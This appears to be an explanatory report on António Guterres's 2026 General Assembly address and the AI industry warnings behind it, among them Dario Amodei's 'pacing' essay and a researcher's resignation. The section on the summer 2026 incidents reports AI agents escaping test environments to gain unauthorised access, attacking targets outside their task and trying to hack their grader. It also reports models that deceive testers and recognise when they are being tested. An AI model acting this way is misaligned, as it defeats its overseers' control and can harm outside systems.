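# Guterres's appeal to AI developers' own warnings in his 2026 General Assembly address

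## How the United Nations deals with AI, and how to tell whether a speech worked

On 22 September 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), gave his last address to the General Assembly and its 193 member states before leaving office, which he was due to do on 31 December after almost ten years. He told leaders that the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) were now sounding the alarm, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). Reuters reported in Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026) that he asked governments for shared information on safety risks, cooperation on testing, a "responsible pacing" of AI and an international framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight.

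He spoke just before the general debate, the yearly series of speeches by heads of state and government that opens each Assembly session. His speech was not binding, and the effects such a speech can have depend on which part of the UN takes it up.

### What each UN body can do

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and speaks for the organisation, but cannot make law and works mainly by persuading governments and bringing them together. His one formal tool is Article 99 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, which lets him put before the Security Council anything he considers a possible threat to international peace and security. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) calls this the most important of the Charter's five articles on the office in matters of peace and security, because it allows the Secretary-General to start a discussion in the Council. He cannot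 decide the outcome. When Guterres invoked the article in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, the Council met within days, but the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution.

*On UN Good Offices*, published by Global Observatory in July 2026, argues that a divided Security Council can leave a Secretary-General more room for "good offices", the discreet mediation that a Secretary-General can begin before the Council has agreed on anything. The argument applies only partly to AI. Mediation requires two parties who want to end a quarrel, whereas rules on AI require governments to accept limits on something many of them want more of. The Secretary-General also needs an audience. Nearly 130 leaders came to New York in September 2026, Reuters reported, but President Xi Jinping of China and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa did not attend.

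The General Assembly has the widest remit in the UN but little power to compel governments. Under Article 10 of the Charter, it may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. Each state has one vote, so a resolution on AI is a recommendation supported by most of the governments that voted, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The Assembly can make decisions about the UN itself, such as approving its budget and setting up new bodies. Most of what the UN has built on AI depends on the Assembly's power to set up bodies.

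UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can require governments to pass laws. In 2004, resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI is legally conceivable. It would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Those five include the two countries with the leading AI companies. The American government could therefore block a resolution, and President Donald Trump told the Assembly on the same day as Guterres's address that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted more international cooperation, but he also said that his country meant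 to take part in the race to build the most advanced models.

States can also agree to a treaty, though it binds only those that join. Guterres has asked for one on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He repeated the request to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, in a speech that Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covered. In the same speech, he asked for something looser for the most advanced civilian systems: common baselines, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and work "toward" a framework.

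### What the UN has built so far

According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Guterres first raised AI in the Assembly in 2017, when he warned of its possible effects on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". In 2023 he set up an advisory body of 39 people, including technology executives, officials and academics. Member states themselves took three further steps.

The first was the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 together with a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. It is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that contains what *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) describes as universal principles for governing AI.

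In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members who assess evidence about AI's effects, as Guterres explained at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss AI policy, with companies, researchers and civil society also present. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Scientific Panel gives them all the same evidence to work from.

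Neither body can inspect a company or order anyone to do anything. The multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that Guterres proposed in September would go further, because he wants independent oversight behind it. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary guide of the same name, which is a different thing.)

### Frontier AI, loss of control, pause and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next, so a rule that names particular models soon covers the wrong ones. When Guterres asks for baselines for frontier AI, he means minimum requirements for whichever systems are most capable at the time.

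Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Scientific Panel released a brief on this risk shortly before the 2026 general debate. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had told the Geneva meeting in July that frontier models had proved able in tests to deceive people and to recognise when they were being tested. The second ability makes the first harder to measure, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

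Speakers in the debate often confuse two common remedies, pausing and pacing. A pause halts the development of more capable AI, either for a set time or until a condition is met, such as a proof of safety. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up while development continues. Guterres asked for pacing. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying at a press conference on 16 September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". That leaves room for pauses without those defects. The same defects would also undermine a voluntary slowdown, because a company that slows down alone, with nobody able to check, loses ground to the ones that don't.

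### The argument in its simplest form

Guterres devoted nearly half of his remarks on 16 September to AI, by the count in Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). The argument he made there, and again in the Assembly six days later, has three steps:

1. People who build AI say that it is dangerous.
2. They are in a position to know.
3. So governments must act.

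The first step can be checked against the public record. It concerns the developers' alarm, meaning public warnings about the dangers of AI by executives or staff of the companies that build it. Bengio's warnings don't count, because he is an academic. Guterres told reporters that a growing number of those building AI were sounding the alarm, and that some called for a pause and many for guardrails, by which he meant rules to keep the technology safe and accountable.

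His reason for the second step was that these people stand "on the frontlines of the development of AI". Their warning, as he relayed it, was that development is racing ahead of "our understanding of the risks". *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety* reports that he made a similar point in Geneva in July, when he said that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it". So the developers appear in his argument mainly as witnesses to how little anyone understands. They can be good witnesses to that and still be unable to say how large the danger is, unlike an engineer who has measured a known fault.

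The third step does not follow from the other two alone, since governments leave many dangerous things to their makers or to the courts. Guterres therefore added the premise that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, "including from AI threats". He then said that AI and its risks do not stop at borders, which turns a case for national action into a case for joint action. The argument leaves open how much governments should do, which could range from requiring companies to report accidents to forbidding them to train larger models.

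An appeal to developers' own warnings suits the UN because most member states have no laboratory that could examine a frontier model. Macron implied as much in the general debate when he demanded that countries "build the capacity to audit these models." Diplomats who cannot judge the technology can still judge who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. A warning is more credible when it could hurt the speaker's business, but AI companies may also have commercial reasons to call their products powerful.

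### Four effects a speech can have

On 22 September delegates gave Guterres sustained applause when he spoke about a Palestinian state, making polluters pay and reforming international institutions. Reuters's account does not list AI among the topics they applauded. But applause is a poor measure of whether the speech worked. A better measure is whether it had any of four effects, ordered here from least to most demanding for governments.

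The lowest level is agenda, where the subject gets a place on the programme of a body that could act on it. In September 2025, South Korea held the Security Council's presidency and convened a session on AI, which South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired (UN News, 2025). Such meetings are easy to get because the presidency passes to another member every month, vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, and members can hold a discussion without having to agree on anything.

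The next level up is repetition, when states make the argument their own. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the Assembly in September 2026 that it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" not to take up the regulation of AI and the big technology companies. Lula shared Guterres's conclusion, but in Xinhua's account he blamed the companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and did not cite their warnings as evidence. A leader's demand for AI rules therefore doesn't show by itself that the leader has adopted Guterres's argument, because many governments wanted such rules for reasons of their own, such as jobs or the concentration of wealth, and would have asked for them without any warnings from developers.

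The next effect is adoption, which means that states agree on a text or create a body. The clearest example is the Assembly's decision in August 2025 to establish the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Guterres welcomed the decision (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, 2025). The 2023 advisory body does not count in the same way, because a Secretary-General can appoint advisers on his own authority, so its existence is little evidence of what governments were willing to do.

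A speech has its highest effect when states or companies change what they do. Guterres pointed to the Cold War, when rivals set up channels to avoid misunderstandings and control escalation. Washington and Moscow, for example, opened a direct line in 1963 and used it in later crises. The equivalent for AI would be a government starting to tell a rival about dangerous incidents, or a company holding back a model until outsiders have tested it. An announcement of either step ranks lower until it happens.

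A company may change its practice without any UN text, and the Assembly may adopt a text that has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Governments may also refuse what a speech asks, which is still a response, though not the one the speaker wanted. Trump said of AI in the general debate that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in".

An event that follows a speech may have other causes. Guterres warned the Assembly about AI in 2017, and the Assembly created the Scientific Panel in 2025. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people began to use such systems. That probably did more to make governments want a panel than any speech to the Assembly. South Korea also has its own reasons to put AI on an agenda, such as the plans Lee announced in September 2026 for a global AI hub in his country.

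Dates can sometimes show that a speech did not cause an action that seems to answer it. On Sunday 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a mechanism by which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Two days later Guterres urged the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging safety risks. The proposal was therefore not a response to his speech. It came out of talks between the two governments on a dialogue of their own. A government that took a step it had earlier refused, and gave the developers' warnings as its reason, would be far better evidence of influence.

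## What Guterres said in September 2026

Guterres made his case on AI twice in a week, to reporters on 16 September and to the General Assembly on 22 September. He reused several phrases, so the two are easy to confuse. The developers' alarm was his main reason for action at the press conference, but in the Assembly he gave it one sentence in a longer argument about power.

### The press conference of 16 September

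The warnings were already in the news when Guterres met reporters. Reuters reported in *Secretario general de la ONU da voz de alarma sobre riesgos* (La República, 2026) that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had asked for slower development. Trump had played down the danger, and the Otago Daily Times put the contrast in its headline, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

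Guterres granted that AI could speed up development, improve learning and strengthen health systems. He then said the world "cannot afford to ignore" the concerns of the people building it.

Guterres concluded that nobody could safely ignore the developers, but he did not say they were right. This precautionary reasoning justifies measures with small drawbacks better than those with large ones. If there is a modest chance that the alarm is warranted, governments lose little by telling each other about dangerous behaviour in new models. Slowing a whole industry would be a far greater sacrifice, and before agreeing to it a government would want to know how likely the danger is, which it cannot learn from the growing number of worried developers.

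He was also cool towards the pause that some developers wanted. His objection was to voluntary pauses with three defects, and each defect is a different way for a pause to fail:

- A pause is isolated if one developer stops while its rivals carry on. Global Issues, which carried the UN's own news report, took him to mean a pause limited to a few countries. But a pause can be just as isolated within one country, if a single company stops and its competitors don't.
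- It is unverifiable if no outsider can confirm that the training of new models has really stopped.
- It is unevenly applied if, for example, one company halts all its work on larger models and another halts only their release to the public.

Guterres told reporters that "we need more than good intentions" if AI development should slow "when risks become too great". According to Xinhua, he also wanted a shared understanding of when increasingly powerful systems may need stronger safeguards. Together, the two remarks suggest a conditional slowdown, in which governments would agree in advance which signs of danger matter and test new systems for them. If the signs appeared, everyone would slow down, and someone would check that they had.

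Xinhua's account includes no threshold, test or inspector, the details governments would find hardest to agree on. Countries that are behind in AI have reason to want a low threshold because it would slow the leaders soon, while the leaders have reason to want a high one.

He also called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. "Runaway" could refer to speed or to loss of control. In Geneva in July, Guterres had described AI as advancing at "runaway speed". Spanish-language coverage of the Assembly address a week later leaned towards loss of control. For example, the headline of El Mostrador's *Guterres alerta sobre una “gran fractura” global y pide gobernar la IA* (2026) has him asking for AI to be governed before it gets out of control. Pacing directly addresses the concern about speed, but it helps against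 loss of control only if researchers use the extra time to find ways of keeping systems controllable.

### The AI passage in the address of 22 September

Guterres's address to the Assembly centred on power. According to ABC News, he described three shifts in power: towards a multipolar world, from governments to a handful of private corporations and individuals, and from humans to machines. AI plays a part in at least the last two. Mahmud (2026) adds in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power* that the shift to machines included autonomous weapons as well as AI in general.

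He then named four tests of power: war and peace, climate, AI, and inequality. The last three were the existential threats from the press conference. AI had taken up much of the press conference, but here it was one of four subjects.

Moyo gives the fullest account of the AI passage. Guterres began by saying that territory, industry and finance used to decide the balance of power, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly do now. He said this new power was highly concentrated and "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences". Six days earlier he had attributed almost the same thought to the developers, as a warning, but in the Assembly he asserted it himself before mentioning them.

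He then said the danger lay in "technology without accountability" rather than in technology itself, by which he meant capability without oversight and decisions without transparency. This diagnosis is convenient for a political audience because governments can supply oversight. It also lets companies go on building larger models as long as somebody supervises them.

The diagnosis fits some dangers better than others. Accountability works well against carelessness and misuse, where a regulator can find the responsible person and make them stop. But if people have lost control of a system, knowing which company built it comes too late to help. To prevent that, oversight would have to include the power to stop a dangerous system from being built or released.

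Guterres then turned to AI developers. The Associated Press paraphrased his sentence about them, and the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe quoted it in Spanish in *Asamblea de la ONU* (2026): "Los propios desarrolladores que crean estos sistemas están dando ahora la voz de alarma" (roughly, "the very developers who create these systems are now sounding the alarm").

This is a blunter claim than the one he had made to reporters. He had told them that "a growing number" of builders were worried, which left room for developers who had given no warning, but his sentence to the Assembly has no such qualification. He had also told reporters what the worried developers wanted, but neither Moyo nor the Associated Press has him repeating that to the Assembly. Delegates who knew only this sentence could not tell whether the developers wanted a pause, rules or simply more attention. The word "now" also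 makes the warnings sound somewhat more recent than they were. Guterres had told reporters as early as June 2023 that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*).

Guterres then turned from developers to governments. At the press conference, he said every government had to protect its own citizens. In the Assembly, he asked the most of the governments with the most advanced AI, and Radio Santa Fe reports that he spoke of their responsibility to humanity. The station took this as a clear reference to the United States and China. This is a larger demand than protecting citizens, since the two governments would have to restrain, or at least supervise, their own companies for the benefit of people who cannot vote for them.

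Guterres answered the objection that rivals will not cooperate by pointing to the Cold War, when the nuclear powers cooperated despite distrusting each other. He said AI demanded "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he asked the leading countries for dialogue, transparency and trust.

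The last step was global coordination, which he called indispensable "because this affects us all". This drew on his warning elsewhere in the address about a "Great Fracture". Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) reports that he described this as a division of the world into two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. Pacing would be especially hard in such a world because each bloc would know less about the other's models and could not easily tell whether the other had slowed down.

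### Whether the argument needs the developers

Much of the passage would still hold without the sentence about developers. Even someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could share the complaint that a few companies hold so much power with so little supervision. Governments regulate banks and telephone networks partly for similar reasons, and did so without waiting for bankers to request it.

The Cold War comparison is harder to defend. Nuclear rivals talked because each knew the other could destroy it. To call for the same urgency over AI, Guterres needed to point to a comparable danger. In the passage as Moyo and the Associated Press report it, the developers are the only people besides Guterres who attest to that danger. He also recalled his own 2017 warning, which shows how long he had been worried but is little evidence that he was right.

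Guterres could have cited the findings of the UN's Scientific Panel instead of the developers' warnings. The Panel had warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the timeline in Johnson, and its brief on loss of control had just come out. In Moyo's account, Guterres mentioned the Panel as one of the things the UN had already built but did not cite its findings. Citing them would have let him make the same argument while relying less on people with a commercial interest in AI. It might also have persuaded fewer people, because a government that already distrusts the UN is unlikely to be moved by a Secretary-General quoting a UN panel but may listen to the companies it hopes will win the AI race.

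Guterres complained of an "extraordinary transfer of power" to a handful of corporations and individuals, then relied on warnings from people who run those corporations or work for them. There is some tension between the two positions, but they are compatible, since someone can hold too much power and still tell the truth about a danger. A listener who accepts the complaint nevertheless has good reason to ask what the companies hope to gain from the rules.

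### What he asked for

His requests differ in how much they depend on the developers' alarm. The last column of the table is a judgement about the reasoning behind each request. Guterres did not sort them this way.

| Request | Addressed to | Rests on the developers' alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on emerging safety risks | Countries leading in AI | Largely |
| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | Countries leading in AI | Only partly |
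| Advance the conditions for "responsible pacing", with additional safeguards | All governments | Almost entirely |
| Work towards an AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight | All governments | Partly |
| Keep children from becoming test subjects for unregulated systems | All governments | No |
| Keep life-and-death decisions with humans and rule out killer robots | All governments | No |
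| Include developing countries in the benefits of AI | All governments | No |

Pacing is the proposal that depends most on the developers' warning, because the reason for it is the lag in understanding that Guterres said they were warning about. Someone who rejects that warning has almost no reason to want pacing, though they might still want AI companies to be smaller or better supervised.

Guterres worded his call for pacing cautiously. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, quotes him asking leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". A government could agree to prepare for pacing in this way without slowing anything. He had already implied these conditions when he listed the defects of voluntary pauses: a slowdown would have to be shared, verifiable and applied evenly.

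The request to share information leaves out companies, which usually learn about a new model's dangerous behaviour before any government does because they train and test it first. An American company would have to tell Washington about a risk before Washington could tell Beijing. The developers' alarm supports the request because it suggests that they know something worth reporting.

Joint testing is the easiest of the frontier requests to defend to a sceptic, because there is a case for it even if the developers turn out to be unreliable. A government needs testers who do not work for the companies, whether it believes the developers and wants to measure the danger or suspects them of exaggerating and wants to check. Rivals may still refuse to let each other test their best models.

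Two arguments support the framework. The developers' alarm is a reason to manage risk, and the argument about accountability is a reason for independent oversight even if the risk is smaller than the developers think. It is less clear whether Guterres wanted the framework to be binding. Mahmud reports that he called for "binding international cooperation" on AI governance, but in the passage Slodkowski quotes, he asked leaders only to "work towards" a framework. The softer reading is probably right, because Slodkowski quotes Guterres directly and Mahmud paraphrases him. Guterres did want a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which may explain why Mahmud applied "binding" to AI governance as a whole.

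Guterres used firmer language for measures that leave companies free to build what they like than for those that could restrict them. He said the leading countries "must" share information and cooperate on testing, but on pacing and the framework he asked only for movement in the right direction. The softer wording may have been deliberate, because it gives reluctant governments fewer grounds for refusing. It also makes success hard to judge, since almost any meeting on AI could count as work towards a framework.

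Guterres's demands on children and weapons don't depend on the developers' warnings. The objection to a machine that decides whom to kill is moral, and it would hold even if the machine worked perfectly and its makers had no concerns. The case for protecting children rests on what AI products already do to their users, which parents, teachers and doctors are better placed to describe than the builders of frontier models. Johnson shows that Guterres had already made both demands in July.

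Including developing countries is another separate issue, and it may be in tension with pacing. A government whose citizens have barely begun to use AI could interpret a call for slower progress as a call to stay behind. Guterres can answer that pacing concerns the most capable new systems, while inclusion is mostly about access to existing ones. That answer works as long as the existing systems are good enough for what those countries need.

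### What had changed since 2025

A year earlier, Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, had begun with the founders of the UN, who chose cooperation over chaos after the Second World War. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* reports that he said technology must be "our servant, not our master". This was a principle about how people should relate to machines, and it did not need developers' warnings to support it. In 2026 he kept the principle, saying that humanity must shape AI, but he also claimed that there was a present danger and cited developers' own warnings as evidence.

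Digital Watch's summary of Guterres's 2025 remarks does not mention developers, but it is only two sentences long, so this is weak evidence that he left them out. He already knew the argument before 2026, given what he told reporters in 2023.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, Guterres went from asking governments to study and discuss AI to asking them to prepare to influence how fast companies develop it. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were only weeks old in September 2025, and both were at work a year later. Moyo reports that Guterres described pacing and additional safeguards as the next phase.

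Guterres's position on autonomous weapons had not changed. In the UN's record of the Security Council session held that same month, *10005th Meeting (PM)*, he again calls for a ban on weapons that operate without human control, with a legally binding instrument by 2026. *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026) reported that he was still calling for urgent negotiations on such an instrument about five weeks before that deadline ran out.

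## The industry warnings behind the speech

When Guterres told reporters on 16 September that a growing number of AI builders were sounding the alarm, the most recent warnings were only days old. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, on 8 September and accused the industry of endangering everyone. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development on 12 September, and two of his main rivals agreed with him the same day.

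### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He announced his resignation on X two weeks before Guterres's address. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and a self-improving system would help design its own successors.

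Coxon complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He said some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and he expected systems that could soon "hack anything". He had three years to observe how the companies behave and what their staff privately fear, so his posts are good evidence of both. They are weaker evidence of what future systems will be able to do, since in the Associated Press's account he did not describe any particular accident or experiment.

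The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is in some ways stronger evidence than the resignation, because a researcher who quits may have a grievance, whereas Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was admitting to a gap in his own field.

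Anthropic had also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That leaves management to decide, case by case, when they conflict and how much to slow down.

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, responded to the resignation the next day by saying he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity's future. Guterres made much the same argument to the Assembly 13 days later. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was also asking countries that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, the Associated Press reported.

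### The incidents of summer 2026

Coxon's posts might have drawn less attention a year earlier. AI companies test new models in closed environments, where a model can attempt risky tasks, such as simulated cyberattacks, without affecting outside computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of such environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

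OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It was caused by a swarm, or large group, of agents working together. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the swarm attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm also tried to hack into the grader that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

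Amodei runs OpenAI's closest rival, so he is not a neutral source. But he linked to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, and he acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face case as one company's failure, and that all frontier companies should behave as if it had happened to them.

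The incidents show that models already do things their developers do not want, and that the developers' precautions can fail. They are weaker evidence for full loss of control, because both companies could still halt their evaluations. Engineers would call them near misses. How much a near miss matters depends on how quickly the systems are becoming more powerful, which is the central question of Amodei's essay.

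### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published the essay on a Saturday, four days after Coxon resigned. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation. Amodei gave two other reasons for his change of mind.

One warning was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a better model does better research, which produces a better model sooner. People trying to understand the models don't automatically get faster at the same rate. Amodei feared that the process, if left unchecked, could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

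Anthropic had raised this concern in a report on 4 June, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* singles out. According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, Anthropic's Claude models were by then writing 80% of the company's code and proposing research directions. One of its founders wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. By September, Amodei had gone further, saying that a slowdown had to happen.

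His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a more capable swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

News reports shortened this to a warning that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, but Amodei gave a range, called the scenario "my worry", and made it depend on alignment failing to improve. The range runs from March to September 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early to say whether he was right. If no such attack has happened by late 2027, it may still be hard to tell whether he overestimated the danger or companies took precautions.

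Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He thought the proposal "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

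So his case for slowing down depends on the danger being serious and on alignment researchers making good use of the time. Someone who accepts the danger but doubts the research will succeed has less reason to want pacing, and may prefer a longer halt or a ban on the most dangerous systems.

### What pacing would involve

Amodei ruled out a halt to training or technical progress. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

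Under the proposal for embedded evaluators, each frontier company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its own employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

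Amodei had a good reason for wanting evaluators inside Anthropic. The company already published risk reports and model descriptions that ran to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators who can walk around the company have a better chance of finding what it left out.

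Anthropic committed to this measure at once, without waiting for other companies. Evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, however. They can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but only after it has made one.

**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A government could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption or imposing the limit itself.

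**Coordination with authoritarian governments.** ABC News reports that Amodei described several possible agreements, from the most feasible to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves.

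Amodei argued that each side would give up relatively little strategic advantage under a speed limit that slowed it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He modelled the idea on Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The comparison is weakest on verification, because satellites could be used to count missile silos but can't show what a company is doing with the computers inside a data centre. Amodei acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult.

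Berkowitz also quotes Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, who asked the American government the same day for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and give the government "the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe". She also wanted Washington to stop sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

Amodei therefore wanted China to accept limits while the United States tried to keep it behind. He saw no contradiction, since he thought coordinated pacing could give American developers time for safety work without their country losing its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably read his plan as an attempt to make that lead permanent.

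### What the other executives endorsed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the post in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised OpenAI would have them too. He gave no figure for how much slower development should be and said only that OpenAI would have "more to share soon".

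Altman and Amodei differed on how much they needed the government. ABC News reported that Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Amodei wanted government support for at least part of the coordination. Altman's position allows faster action but leaves more of the decision with the companies.

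Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". He made no commitment in the post, and it is unclear whether he was endorsing the whole plan or only the need to slow down. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity. Berkowitz's report from that day quotes Altman and Musk but not Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so it does not show where Google stood.

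The agreement was therefore broad on the principle but covered few details. Altman and Amodei had each promised to give evaluators access, but no two of the three had agreed on a speed. Still, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) already discussed "new commitments" from industry leaders on 14 September, two days before Guterres met reporters.

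### Who disagreed, and what the companies went on building

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, and they cannot take a model back after release. A law that lets a government block unsafe models could therefore restrict these developers more than it restricts companies that keep their models on their own computers.

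Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the proposed measures would address the danger Amodei described. President Trump opposed a slowdown.

Amodei, Altman and Musk all run American companies, so Guterres could not tell from their agreement whether Chinese developers shared their alarm. Any worldwide slowdown would require Chinese developers to take part too.

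Meanwhile, the companies kept developing AI. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, and it put off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and, Karpf notes, was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. The Council on Foreign Relations had cited reports in June that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

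Anthropic announced more specific limits on its own work on 30 November, eleven weeks after the essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait is understandable because its rivals had no such rule, and it illustrates why Guterres distrusted slowdowns by a single company.

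Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Embedded evaluators had already begun work at the company.

### Which warnings Guterres drew on

Guterres named no person or company in Xinhua's account of the press conference or Moyo's account of the address. The Singapore broadcaster CNA connected his remarks to growing calls from AI companies for a slowdown, but did not attribute that connection to him. He did cite developers' warnings, and several prominent ones had appeared in the preceding days. It is an inference that he meant those warnings in particular, and the inference is stronger for some of his phrases than for others.

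| Guterres in September 2026 | Closest match in the industry |
|---|---|
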